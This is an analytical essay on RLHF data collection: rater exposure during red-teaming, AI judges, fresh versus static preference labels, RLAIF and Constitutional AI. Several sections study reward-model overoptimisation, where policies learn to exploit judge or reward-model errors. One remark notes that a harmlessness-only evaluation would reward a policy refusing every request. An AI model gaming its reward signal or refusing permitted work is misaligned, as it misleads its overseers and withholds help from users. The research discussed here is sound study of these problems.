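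Ganguli and colleagues don't list professional counseling among their measures, but their reviewers could talk to one another and to the researchers on Slack. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report in which US data workers describe their conditions, has a section on the absence of mental health protections. The cost of counseling seems manageable. If a rater earning $15 an hour gets a paid one-hour session after every 80 hours of work, and the counselor charges $120, counseling costs $135 for every 960 comparisons, or about 14 cents each. That would add about 8% to the price of a five-minute comparison with the 33% overhead assumed earlier. Counseling may help people who are already distressed, but topic choice and paid alternatives act earlier and probably prevent more harm.

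### Whether better models spare raters

A safer policy produces fewer harmful responses to the same prompts, so raters who work the same hours should see fewer of them. Over several rounds of testing and retraining one Llama 2 model, the number of prompts each red-teamer found per hour that triggered a violating response fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

How a safer model affects raters' exposure depends on how the developer decides when to stop. If it books a fixed number of hours, raters see a quarter as many violations. If it wants 1,000 violations to train on, raters see all 1,000, and the work takes about 2,200 hours instead of 560. They spend most of that time inventing attacks that fail, so collecting a fixed number of violations may be harder on raters when the model is safer.

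Raters may also need longer conversations to get a harmful output. Meta found that multi-turn conversations were more likely than single questions to draw unsafe responses across the models it tested. That gives raters a reason to keep pushing after a refusal, although Meta does not report how raters' behavior changed from one model version to the next.

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic used a reward model to score how easily raters could provoke harmful outputs. On these scores, policies trained by reinforcement learning became harder to provoke as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, but raters' own reports of success showed no clear trend with size. The researchers had trained the policies to raise the reward model's scores, so the raters' reports are better evidence of what people experienced.

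Automation may also leave people with the worst material. *Locating Risk* describes this pattern in data work generally, where machines take over routine labeling and people get more of the complex and sensitive tasks. A developer can limit this in later safety rounds by keeping the old labels for failures it already understands and asking raters only about new ones. The reward model could still learn from the existing examples of threats or abuse, and raters would not have to read more of the same kind.

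### Handing the reading to AI judges

The strongest argument for using AI judges here is that no person has to read the harmful outputs. Replacing people would matter most in safety work, where labeling can distress raters. Anthropic replaced its human harmlessness labels with AI-generated ones in Constitutional AI. A judge model may also have broader knowledge than an ordinary rater. Ganguli and colleagues found that some raters had asked for instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine, and weren't sure the raters had the expertise to evaluate the answers.

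However, harm is partly a matter of human judgment. Anthropic deliberately left the word undefined, so its raters' reactions set the standard. People also disagree about what is harmful, and an AI judge that gave the same verdict every time would hide that disagreement. When three reviewers and the original red-teamer rated an attack's success on a five-point scale, their agreement was only 0.32 by Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they left out the original red-teamer.

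But low agreement doesn't show that an AI judge would do worse. Anthropic's method also recorded only one rater's view of each pair, and about 50 people supplied most of the data. Of the 115 red-teamers who answered a demographic survey, about four in five were white and none was under 25. To test the objection, a developer would have to compare the AI judge's verdicts with those of a more varied group of people, especially where those people disagree.

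Some raters would belong to the groups that harmful responses are about. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* argues that members of stereotyped groups can use their own experience to help address harms to their group. They may notice insults that others miss, but they would also be reading attacks on people like themselves. A developer that wants their judgment has particular reason to keep their sessions short and let them choose their topics.

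AI judges don't entirely eliminate people's exposure to harmful outputs, because people may have labeled the examples used to train them. One red-teamer interviewed for *Organization Matters* explained that workers label harmful content to train automated labeling tools. That labeling could happen just once, however, whereas a developer that relies on human raters exposes them to harmful outputs in every safety round.

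A developer can also have an AI judge decide the clear cases and send the rest to people. Suppose 1,000 comparisons have the same mix as Meta's, so that about 530 contain something unsafe. If the AI judge decides all but 100, and each of those 100 contains a possibly unsafe response, raters see far less harmful text in total. But a rater who still judges 96 pairs a day would see possibly unsafe text in all of them, instead of in about 51. To keep daily exposure from rising, the developer would have to cut each rater's time on this work roughly in half.

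## Fresh against static labels at equal numbers

Sending each new policy back to raters makes sense only if the new labels are worth more than the old ones. In a form that an experiment can test, the claim is that comparisons of the latest model's responses produce a better policy than the same number of comparisons of older responses. It has three premises:

- Reward models lose accuracy on the responses of a newly trained policy.
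- Fresh labels restore that accuracy.
- Training against the more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

"The same number" of labels can mean the number in the reward model's training set or the number the developer has paid for. If a developer buys 1,000 labels in each of four rounds and trains only on the newest 1,000, the training set stays the same size, but by the fourth round the developer has paid for 4,000 labels.

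### Accuracy on new responses

A model's own responses differ from those in stored datasets. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) took 2,000 prompts from a public preference dataset and compared the stored responses with ones written by the models to be trained. Every model tended to give its own responses the higher probability. This doesn't show that a reward model trained on the stored responses would score the new ones inaccurately.

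*CharacterFlywheel* has more direct evidence, because its reward models learned from paid raters' choices. For each dated batch described earlier, the table gives the accuracy of the reward model trained only on earlier batches, then that of the model also trained on the new batch.

| Batch | Stored conversations, before | Stored conversations, after | Live chats, before | Live chats, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
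| October 18 | 57.2% | 72.1% | 50.3% | 64.4% |
| November 18 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 51.0% | 62.8% |
| December 29 | 61.9% | 74.2% | 54.6% | 66.9% |

Before training on a batch of live chats, the reward model did little better than guessing. Training on the batch raised its accuracy by 12 to 17 points on stored conversations and 12 to 14 points on live chats. Near-ties can't explain the low starting accuracy, because training can't improve predictions of choices that are close to random.

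The losses, however, look sudden rather than gradual. The September reward model scored 72.5% on September's stored conversations, then 57.2% on October's, 55.8% on November's and 57.5% on December's. Its accuracy fell 15 points on the first new batch and then stayed about level, although the policy kept changing. One policy update may be enough to move responses outside the range the reward model covers. Alternatively, the reward model may have learned the particular prompts, characters and raters in its training data.

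Two details of the project make the second explanation more plausible. Meta drew responses from a pool of models and created others by having a model rewrite responses according to experts' instructions, so a new batch did not come only from the newest policy. Comparisons from one live chat also share a conversation and a rater. Unless Meta kept whole conversations out of the training data, some of the gain on a batch came from training on other parts of the same chats.

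Anthropic's first reward models held up better on unfamiliar text when the distinction was coarse. Its researchers scored responses from Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a public set of a few thousand conversations between people and chatbots in which each chatbot response is labeled harmful or not. The harmful responses got significantly lower scores, even though these chatbots probably wrote quite differently from Anthropic's models. Nearly all of Anthropic's comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, but the researchers also used them to help train policies less than a fiftieth of that size. Training was less stable for the small models, which the researchers attributed to the mismatch between those models' responses and the labeled ones. Old labels seem to teach a reward model to tell bad responses from good ones in general, but they are probably less useful for choosing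 between two good responses from a new policy.

Some of what looks like staleness comes from having too few labels. Another Anthropic experiment split the comparisons into two halves and fitted a reward model to each. The researchers trained a policy against the first reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the second reward model gave lower scores. The labels in both halves were equally old, so the gap came from errors specific to the first half, which the policy had learned to exploit. More static labels would also reduce such errors. Fresh labels would be most useful for errors that the two halves share, which this experiment can't detect.

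### From accuracy to a better policy

A developer can miss a real gain in accuracy by testing on noisy labels. Meta had three raters judge each pair in a set drawn from user traffic and trained reward models on the results. On test pairs labeled by one randomly chosen rater, the trained models were 58.9% to 60.2% accurate, compared with 59.0% for a baseline that hadn't trained on these labels. On test pairs where all three raters agreed, the trained models were about 71% accurate, compared with 66.8% for the baseline. Training on one rater's choice per pair worked as well as training only on unanimous pairs.

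Meta's evidence that better reward models lead to better policies is less clear. After the public launch, seven of eight new versions of the character model raised both the breadth of engagement (by up to 8.8%) and its depth (by up to 19.4%) in week-long tests on users. But Meta changed much more than the labels between versions. The ninth version gained 1.7% in breadth from generating images on request, and the tenth gained another 2.1%, mainly from letting the model decide when to send an image.

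One repair comes closer to testing the third premise. The model often answered Hindi prompts in English, and the reward model favored the English responses. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct that bias and added training examples based on failures in user traffic. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. The labels helped because they covered a known error, whereas a random batch of the same size from the latest policy might have contained few Hindi conversations.

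A reward model that is accurate enough for one policy can also mislead the next, as happened with the twelfth version of Meta's character model. Meta addressed this by training the policy less aggressively, which requires no new labels.

### Two tests with human raters

Anthropic's researchers ran the best-known test of whether fresh labels beat the same number of static ones. Their online policies had already beaten one trained on static labels, but the online policies also had more labels and better settings, such as a reward model that could read conversations twice as long. So the researchers did two new training runs with the same settings, on helpfulness only. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base set, and the other used about 15,000 each from the base, rejection-sampling and online sets. The researchers fitted a reward model to each dataset, trained a policy against it and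 had raters compare snapshots of the two policies.

Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The researchers show this in a chart of Elo scores. They conclude that online training works and that the gains "are not merely due to increased dataset size or hyperparameter changes".

The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the value of fresh labels, for several reasons:

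- Only a third of the mixture was online data. Another third came from rejection sampling on the old context-distilled model, and could account for much of the gain.
- The prompts differed. Each policy trained on the prompts from its own comparisons, plus prompts that a model had written. Newer prompts alone had improved Meta's character model.
- The online labels also came from the most practiced raters.
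- The responses in the online set came from policies that Anthropic had trained on well over 100,000 comparisons. The two datasets were equal in size, but a developer starting with a budget of 44,000 labels could not have produced the second one.

Anthropic had 22,000 online helpfulness comparisons, so it could have tested 22,000 online labels against 22,000 base labels. The online labels might even have done worse, because a reward model trained only on good responses learns little about bad ones. A third run on an equal mixture of the two would show whether freshness or variety matters more.

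Ziegler and colleagues (2019) also compared one-time and continuous collection at equal numbers of labels. Continuous collection made little difference on the style tasks, perhaps because a policy can learn a cheerful tone without moving far from the starting model, which would leave little for fresh labels to correct. It helped on summaries, but raters there liked copied text, so fresh labels may have made the policy better at copying, which the researchers didn't want.

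### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, control more of these factors by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters, which labels the comparisons and later measures the policy's true quality. The policy has 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trains against have 70 million or 160 million. Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score on the small reward model keeps rising while its gold score falls.

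Each of the four rounds supplies preferences on 1,000 prompts. The algorithm keeps the prompts fixed and replaces the responses with new ones from the latest policy, which removes one of the problems with Anthropic's comparison. The researchers tried three ways of building the reward model's training set:

- Use only the newest 1,000 comparisons.
- Draw 1,000 comparisons from all the rounds so far.
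- Pool everything, which makes 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round.

They restarted the policy from the same supervised model each time.

By the fourth round, all three configurations beat the first round. The difference was largest when the policy moved far from its starting point. Beyond a KL divergence of about 200, the first round's policy collapsed to negative gold scores, while the later ones stayed positive. Because the newest-only and sampled sets were no larger than the first round's, this is direct evidence that fresh labels are worth more than static ones in a training set of equal size. The evidence is statistically limited, though, because the newest-only configuration had four random seeds and most others had eight.

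Sampling from all the rounds did slightly better than using only the newest labels, which suggests that some old comparisons are worth keeping even if that means using fewer new ones. Pooling all the labels did best, particularly at KL divergences between 50 and 200. But pooling also gives the reward model four times as many labels, and Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work showing that larger datasets reduce overoptimisation by themselves.

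The experiment has no run with 4,000 labels collected all at once from the starting model. A developer choosing between one large order and four small ones needs that comparison, because either choice means paying for 4,000 labels. Wolf and colleagues show that the fourth batch of 1,000 labels is better than the first, but not that the four batches together beat 4,000 static labels.

Gains from repeating the process shrank after the third round for most configurations, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every design. Within each round, the reward model's scores drifted away from the gold scores again once the policy had moved well beyond the labeled responses.

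The second failure came from continuing to train the previous round's policy instead of restarting. A policy that had overoptimised in the first two rounds didn't recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had become less varied, which left few different outputs for further training to learn from. Starting from a point partway between the old starting model and the latest policy worked better, especially with the larger reward models, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Fresh labels can therefore correct the reward model, but they may not repair a policy that an earlier reward model has already damaged.

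Wolf and colleagues also consider whether repeated rounds reach a point where another round would change nothing. At that point, a developer who trains a policy against the reward model, collects labels on the new responses and refits gets the same reward model back. Repeated rounds provably reach this point if the reward model's loss is well behaved and a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning generally breaks the second condition, because a small change in scores can produce a very different policy. Rounds are therefore not guaranteed to settle down, and a developer has to measure whether the last one helped.

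### Ten times fewer labels

The largest published gain comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm used fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance of one-time collection with 200,000. Both methods started from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated human raters. It made every choice and also scored the final policies on 1,000 prompts that they hadn't trained on.

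For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the policy generates 16 responses and the simulated rater chooses between two of them. Both models then get a small update. Three additions produce the gain.

The first is a small "affirmative nudge" to the policy's training signal. Suppose the reward model gives response A a 70% chance of beating response B. The usual signal is that probability minus one half, so A gets +0.2 and B gets −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number to both. A nudge of 0.05 would give A +0.25 and B −0.15, and the policy would on balance become more likely to write the kinds of responses it already writes. Without the nudge, performance rose and then collapsed, as it had in earlier online methods. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but gave worse results.

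The second is an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks to the reward model, each with its own random starting point and a fixed random component. Each network predicts the rater's choice. Their predictions tend to match on the kinds of responses that past labels cover and differ elsewhere. The networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

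The third is to use that disagreement to choose which pair of responses to label. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. If all 100 networks give response A a 50% chance of winning, the variance is zero and the pair is probably a near-tie. If half say 90% and half say 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and one label would settle the disagreement. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

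Asghari and colleagues also project a 1,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. They fit a curve to the win rate w after n choices:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b).

Here a is the number of choices at which the policy wins half its comparisons with the starting model, and b sets how quickly its losses shrink after that. They extend the two fitted curves and predict that a million choices with the new algorithm would match a billion with one-time collection. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice each, so the prediction extends the one-time curve 5,000-fold beyond its last measurement. The prediction implies that a 50-fold increase in labels for the new algorithm is worth a 5,000-fold increase for one-time collection. A slightly different value of b for either curve would change the predicted 1,000-fold saving in labels by a large factor.

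### Fresh responses, better pairs and better training

The tenfold gain comes from more than fresh labels. DeepMind also tested two intermediate methods, which help separate the sources of improvement. Periodic collection uses the familiar rounds, here with 25,600 choices in each. Online collection uses the small updates and the nudge, but picks the two responses at random. The full algorithm adds the choice of informative pairs. The table lists these results alongside other comparisons of policies trained on labels of different freshness.

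| Comparison | Who chose | Fresher responses? | Which pairs? | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: continuous against one-time | People | Yes | No special selection | Reward model refitted during the run |
| Anthropic: mixture against base set | People | For a third of the labels | Reward model picked the responses in another third | Same |
| Wolf and colleagues: newest 1,000 against first 1,000 | Simulated rater | Yes | No special selection | Same |
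| Asghari and colleagues: periodic against one-time | Simulated rater | Yes | No special selection | Same |
| Asghari and colleagues: online against periodic | Simulated rater | Yes, every 64 choices | No special selection | Incremental updates and the nudge |
| Asghari and colleagues: full algorithm against online | Simulated rater | No | Most uncertain pair | Nearly the same |

Only the third and fourth rows vary the freshness of the responses alone. The fourth is also a fair comparison for a developer with a fixed budget, because the periodic and one-time versions used the same total number of choices. Asghari and colleagues report that all three alternatives did much better than one-time collection, but they show the size of each gain only in a chart.

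The headline result, a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices, comes from some combination of constant updating, the nudge and the selection of pairs. Periodic rounds can't explain it, because a schedule with rounds of 25,600 choices would still be in its first round and would have collected responses only from the starting model.

The choice of training method affects how much a developer gains from fresh labels. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly on fresh choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than one-time collection but fell well short of their online method. Meta's character team kept the starting model and training data the same and replaced an online form of DPO with a method that learns from the scores of all the responses generated for a prompt. Engagement breadth rose by 1.52%, about as much as newer prompts had added.

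Sampling from the latest model does not by itself produce well-chosen pairs. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the term "passive exploration" for methods that rely on the current policy's randomness to produce useful comparisons. They consider this inefficient because, as Li and colleagues also argue, the policy may almost never write the best response. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the same criticism but adds that training on the current policy's responses can still expose ranking mistakes.

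Zhang and colleagues instead give a bonus to responses unlike those in past comparisons. They represent each pair as a vector, ψ, and summarize all earlier pairs in a matrix, V. The bonus is proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ).

Suppose all past pairs pointed in the same direction, with length 1, and V started as the identity matrix. The bonus for another such pair would fall to a half after three comparisons and to a tenth after 99. A pair in a new direction would keep its full bonus of 1. The old labels are useful here even if stale, because they record what the developer has already asked about.

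A developer can also choose carefully which pairs to label without collecting fresh responses. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to decide how to spread a fixed labeling budget over candidate pairs, and examines how that allocation affects the final policy. A team that can't retrain often could apply this idea to responses it already has.

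The earlier literature on "online" training mostly concerns where the responses come from. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites three studies from 2024 and 2025, including one by Tajwar and others, as suggesting that online preference learning often beats learning from fixed samples, though it still defends work on offline methods. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) is an early recipe for repeated rounds of DPO. This work supports sampling from the current policy, but not necessarily paying people to judge the results.

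*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) objects that fully online methods must often consult a judge, which raises computing and labeling costs. It describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of pairs from the current policy before training and mixes it with older data. Anthropic's mixture was an early version of this idea with human labels.

### What simulated raters leave out

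Five studies bear directly on the value of fresh labels. Three used people (Ziegler and colleagues, Anthropic, and Meta's character project) and two used simulated raters (Wolf and colleagues at University College London, and DeepMind). Meta's test with dated batches measured only the reward model's accuracy, so only two of the four studies that compared policies used human labels. Both of those changed something besides the freshness of the responses, and the cleanest experiments all used simulated raters.

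The reason is largely cost. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, say that choosing questions for human raters during training is expensive, so developers replace the raters with reward models called "AutoRaters". Labels on new policies can't be shared between random seeds, because each seed produces a different policy. Repeating four rounds of 1,000 labels over eight seeds could take 32,000 human comparisons for a single configuration. That would cost $32,000 at the earlier estimate of $1.00 per chat comparison, and Wolf and colleagues tested many configurations.

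Simulated raters differ from people in ways that probably favor fresh labels. DeepMind's simulator uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn two scores into a probability, then draws a choice at random with that probability. The reward model being trained assumes the same formula, so its assumptions about raters are exactly right. Human raters get tired, change their standards and follow instructions that a developer rewrites halfway through, and they may find it harder to tell two good responses apart. None of these problems makes a simulator's judgment worse from one round to the next.

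Agnihotri and colleagues model each rater with two numbers. One measures how carefully the rater chooses, from picking at random to always taking the response that seems better. The other measures how close the rater's idea of a good response is to the true one. Their algorithm uses old preference labels more effectively by estimating how competent the rater was. If the fresh labels come from hurried raters and the old ones from careful raters, the old labels may be more informative than an equal number of fresh ones.

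A simulator can also go out of date. Google trained the Gemini-based reward model on human judgments of certain responses, so its scores on very different ones are extrapolations. A policy trained on the simulator's choices may learn its errors, and the same simulator then scores those errors as improvements. An algorithm that learns more efficiently from the simulator would also learn its errors more efficiently, which could account for some of the measured advantage over one-time collection. Having people compare the final policies would test this without human labels for the training data. At five minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take about 83 hours.

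Using human raters would take less time than it may seem. A simulated rater answers 64 questions almost at once, whereas 64 people working in parallel would take about five minutes. Twenty thousand choices make 313 batches of 64, or about 26 hours of rating, spread over four working days. The policy would need to update within seconds to avoid leaving the raters idle. Nobody could check a label before the algorithm used it, which was already a problem for Ziegler and colleagues in 2019.

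## AI feedback in place of new human labels

A language model can supply labels within seconds. Developers call these labels AI feedback, and they call training a policy on them reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The developer still samples responses from the latest policy, but a second language model, the judge, picks the better one. This gives the developer fresh comparisons in every round without hiring anyone, and they can replace human labels as long as the judge's choices are close enough to the ones people would make.

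### How a judge labels a pair

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers gave a language model judge instructions for the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and then a conversation with two responses numbered 1 and 2. They recorded the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". A label could therefore be a split such as 60% to 40%, and the reward model was trained on that split rather than only on which response won.

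Judges, especially small models, tend to favor a response because of its place in the prompt. The researchers therefore asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the answers. Suppose a judge gives response A a 70% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when A comes second. Either answer alone looks like a preference, but the average is 55%, a near-tie. Agreement with human labels consistently rose when the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

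Banerjee and colleagues sampled 32 judgments per pair in random order and kept the majority choice. On average, 92% of the votes on helpfulness pairs and 88% of those on summaries matched the majority. The judge was therefore consistent, but it could have been repeating the same mistake. The votes also made up nearly all of the cost, with $1,053 spent on judging the helpfulness pairs and $16 on generating them. Using eight votes per pair instead of 32 would have cut the cost per pair from one cent to about a quarter of a cent.

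### How much label lag remains

In the earlier ten-day calendar, ten raters took five days to label 4,800 comparisons, and the last checks took another day. At 32 votes per pair and about 390 tokens per vote, as in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness data, an AI judge would generate about 60 million tokens to label the same batch. With 100 requests running at once, each producing 100 tokens a second, this would take about 100 minutes. The round would then last roughly four days, which the developer would spend sampling responses, refitting the reward model and training the policy.

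New labeling instructions are also cheaper to apply with an AI judge. One human rater would need 67 weeks to rejudge 5% of Llama 2's first ten batches, but an AI judge could do it for a few hundred dollars, at one or two cents per pair.

Some lag remains because the reward model stays frozen while the policy trains. The Google researchers removed this lag too by having the judge score each response during training. The judge assigned a probability to each rating from 1 to 10, and the score was the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If the judge put half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score was 7.5 before rescaling. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries 60% of the time over those from a policy trained against a reward model that had learned from a judge of the same size.

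Direct scoring requires running the judge throughout training, so the researchers used their smallest model to save compute. It also gives the policy more chances to learn the judge's mistakes, because every update rewards whatever the judge overrates.

### Constitutional AI and RLAIF

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced Anthropic's human harmlessness labels with AI labels in *Constitutional AI*, but kept human labels for helpfulness. They wanted an assistant that explained its objections to harmful requests instead of evading the requests, and they wanted to change its objectives without collecting new human labels each time. AI labels also spared raters from reading harmful text.

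In the first stage of Constitutional AI, an assistant trained only on helpfulness labels answers prompts that red-teamers wrote to provoke harmful responses. It then criticizes and rewrites each answer according to a written principle, and Anthropic fine-tunes a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge model answers a multiple-choice question about which better follows a principle. Anthropic combines these labels with human helpfulness comparisons, fits one reward model to the mixture and trains the policy against it.

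Bai and colleagues replaced tens of thousands of harmlessness labels with about ten principles. People still wrote the principles and the provocative prompts, and provided the helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and think a wider group should revise them.

Raters preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on Anthropic's earlier human labels for harmfulness. But the earlier raters had rewarded evasive answers, while the evaluators in this study were told to prefer the less evasive response when both were equally harmless. Human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed part of the gap. Still, the result shows that a developer can correct a bad labeling standard by rewriting a page of principles.

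*RLAIF vs. RLHF* directly compared AI labels with human labels, which Constitutional AI had not done. The Google researchers trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels of the same dataset, then had people compare the resulting policies. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Human evaluators' preference | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labeled policy over the baseline | 71% | 63% |
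| Human-labeled policy over the baseline | 73% | 64% |
| AI-labeled policy over the human-labeled one | 50% | 52% |
| Directly scored policy over the baseline | 74% | 66% |

None of the differences between the policy trained on human labels and the one trained on AI labels was statistically significant. On harmful prompts, evaluators rated 88% of the AI-label policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for the human-label policy and 64% for the baseline. They rated only harmlessness, so a policy that refused every request would have scored close to 100%.

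This is good evidence that an AI label can be worth as much as a human one on the same pair. It doesn't show what fresh human labels are worth, because both reward models learned from stored pairs in OpenAI's summary dataset and Anthropic's chat dataset. Most of the human labels were also single judgments, often by raters who agreed with Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of pairs. A developer that pays for careful judgments of its own policy's responses gets better labels than these.

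### What a fixed budget buys

The Google researchers compared equal numbers of AI-labeled and human-labeled pairs, although they estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared the two kinds of label at equal budgets. They used three open models (Olmo 3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and two tasks, helpfulness and summarization. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred responses in a dataset, then trained it on the pairs with DPO.

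The human data came from existing datasets. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the users' messages or posts and both responses, and a 32-billion-parameter judge model voted on each pair. The synthetic data cost $0.0102 per helpfulness pair and $0.0194 per summary pair, compared with an assumed $1.30 per human example.

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
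|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Another language model measured quality by comparing each trained model's responses with the responses raters had preferred for 2,048 test prompts. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the trained model's response won.

At every budget from $100 to $1,000, synthetic data matched or beat human data. On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which the win rate stayed level or fell. Olmo's win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons from NVIDIA, barely improved the models until the $13,000 budget, where it beat the best synthetic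 result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. Banerjee and colleagues tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data could overtake synthetic data for Llama and Qwen anywhere in that range.

On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse, as the table shows.

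| Human summary pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 10,000 | $13,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

Qwen could already summarize fairly well before training. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that training on a small dataset damaged this skill before there was enough data to improve it.

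Systematic errors in synthetic data could explain why its benefit levels off early. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two correct answers half the time, but an AI judge picks it 60% of the time. A hundred thousand AI labels would measure the judge's preference almost perfectly but still be ten points off the human rate. A hundred human labels would have a standard error of five points, which more labels would shrink. Banerjee and colleagues give a related explanation, that later synthetic examples added little because one small generator and one judge supplied them all.

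Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help. With a $13,000 budget, Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% on human data and the rest on synthetic data. On average, nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two pure sources. For Llama's summaries, the mixtures had win rates of 52% to 56%, below even the pure human result. But when 95% of the money went to human data, 87% of the helpfulness examples were still synthetic. The experiments also didn't direct the human labels to the pairs that were hard for the judge.

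Training on one human dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, made every model worse. The dataset infers preferences from Reddit votes, counting a comment as better if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post. Comments also gain votes for being funny or visible, and the responses are forum comments rather than an assistant's answers. Banerjee and colleagues restricted the topics, required larger gaps in votes and limited the number of pairs per post, but the results were still poor. The Google researchers had also found no meaningful improvement from this dataset, with either human or AI labels, once they corrected for length.

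### Whether the budget result applies to fresh labels

The outcome depends on the verdicts of a language model judge, which two of the researchers checked on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with the two researchers 72% and 76% of the time, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 12 points or more. The check also doesn't rule out that the judge systematically favors policies trained on AI labels.

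On summaries, the synthetic data's success may partly reflect similar instructions to the two judges. The labeling judge and the evaluation judge were different models, but their prompts opened with the same question and used similar criteria. Policies trained on synthetic summaries wrote 92 tokens on average, against 213 for those trained on human data. Banerjee and colleagues say this difference weighs against length as an explanation for the synthetic data's success, but that holds only if the judge favors long answers, and the evaluation prompt told the judge to penalize summaries that weren't concise.

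The assumed $1.30 matters less than where the human-labeled responses came from, none of which were written by the models in the study. OpenAI collected its summary labels in 2020 on responses from much older models. HelpSteer3 is from 2025 but also contains other models' responses. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in the study, wrote the synthetic data. For Llama at least, the synthetic responses were probably closer to fresh than the human-labeled ones.

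Banerjee and colleagues therefore compared older human-labeled text with newer AI-labeled text and did not try fresh human labels. A developer deciding whether to pay for a new round of human labels would need to sample pairs from its own policy, have both human raters and an AI judge label them, and train on each set of labels.

### Human effort where the judge is unsure

AI labels could still reduce the cost of a human round by handling the easy pairs. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, first have GPT-4o label every pair and fit a reward model to its labels. The reward model learns the common patterns in GPT-4o's choices, so a pair on which it disagrees with GPT-4o's label is likely to be a mistake. They then rank the pairs by how far the reward model scores GPT-4o's choice above the other response, and treat them differently:

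- If GPT-4o's choice scores much higher, they keep the label.
- If the two scores are close, or GPT-4o's choice scores somewhat lower, they send the pair to people.
- If GPT-4o's choice scores much lower, they reverse the label without asking anyone.

Researchers fit the next reward model to the AI labels they kept and the human labels, counting each human label four times, and then repeat the process. By the sixth or seventh repetition, people have labeled 6% of the chat dataset or 7% of the summary dataset. For the 161,000 chat pairs, that is about 9,700 human labels. At $1.30 each, they cost about $12,600, compared with about $209,000 for labeling every pair.

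Xu and colleagues trained policies with DPO on each set of labels and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare them with a supervised baseline.

| Labels | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels on every pair | 51.0% | 59.4% |
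| Corrected human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

However, this study collected no new human labels. The "human" labels came from public datasets. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on them, reversed the 20% to 25% that didn't match its predictions, and treated the resulting labels as correct.

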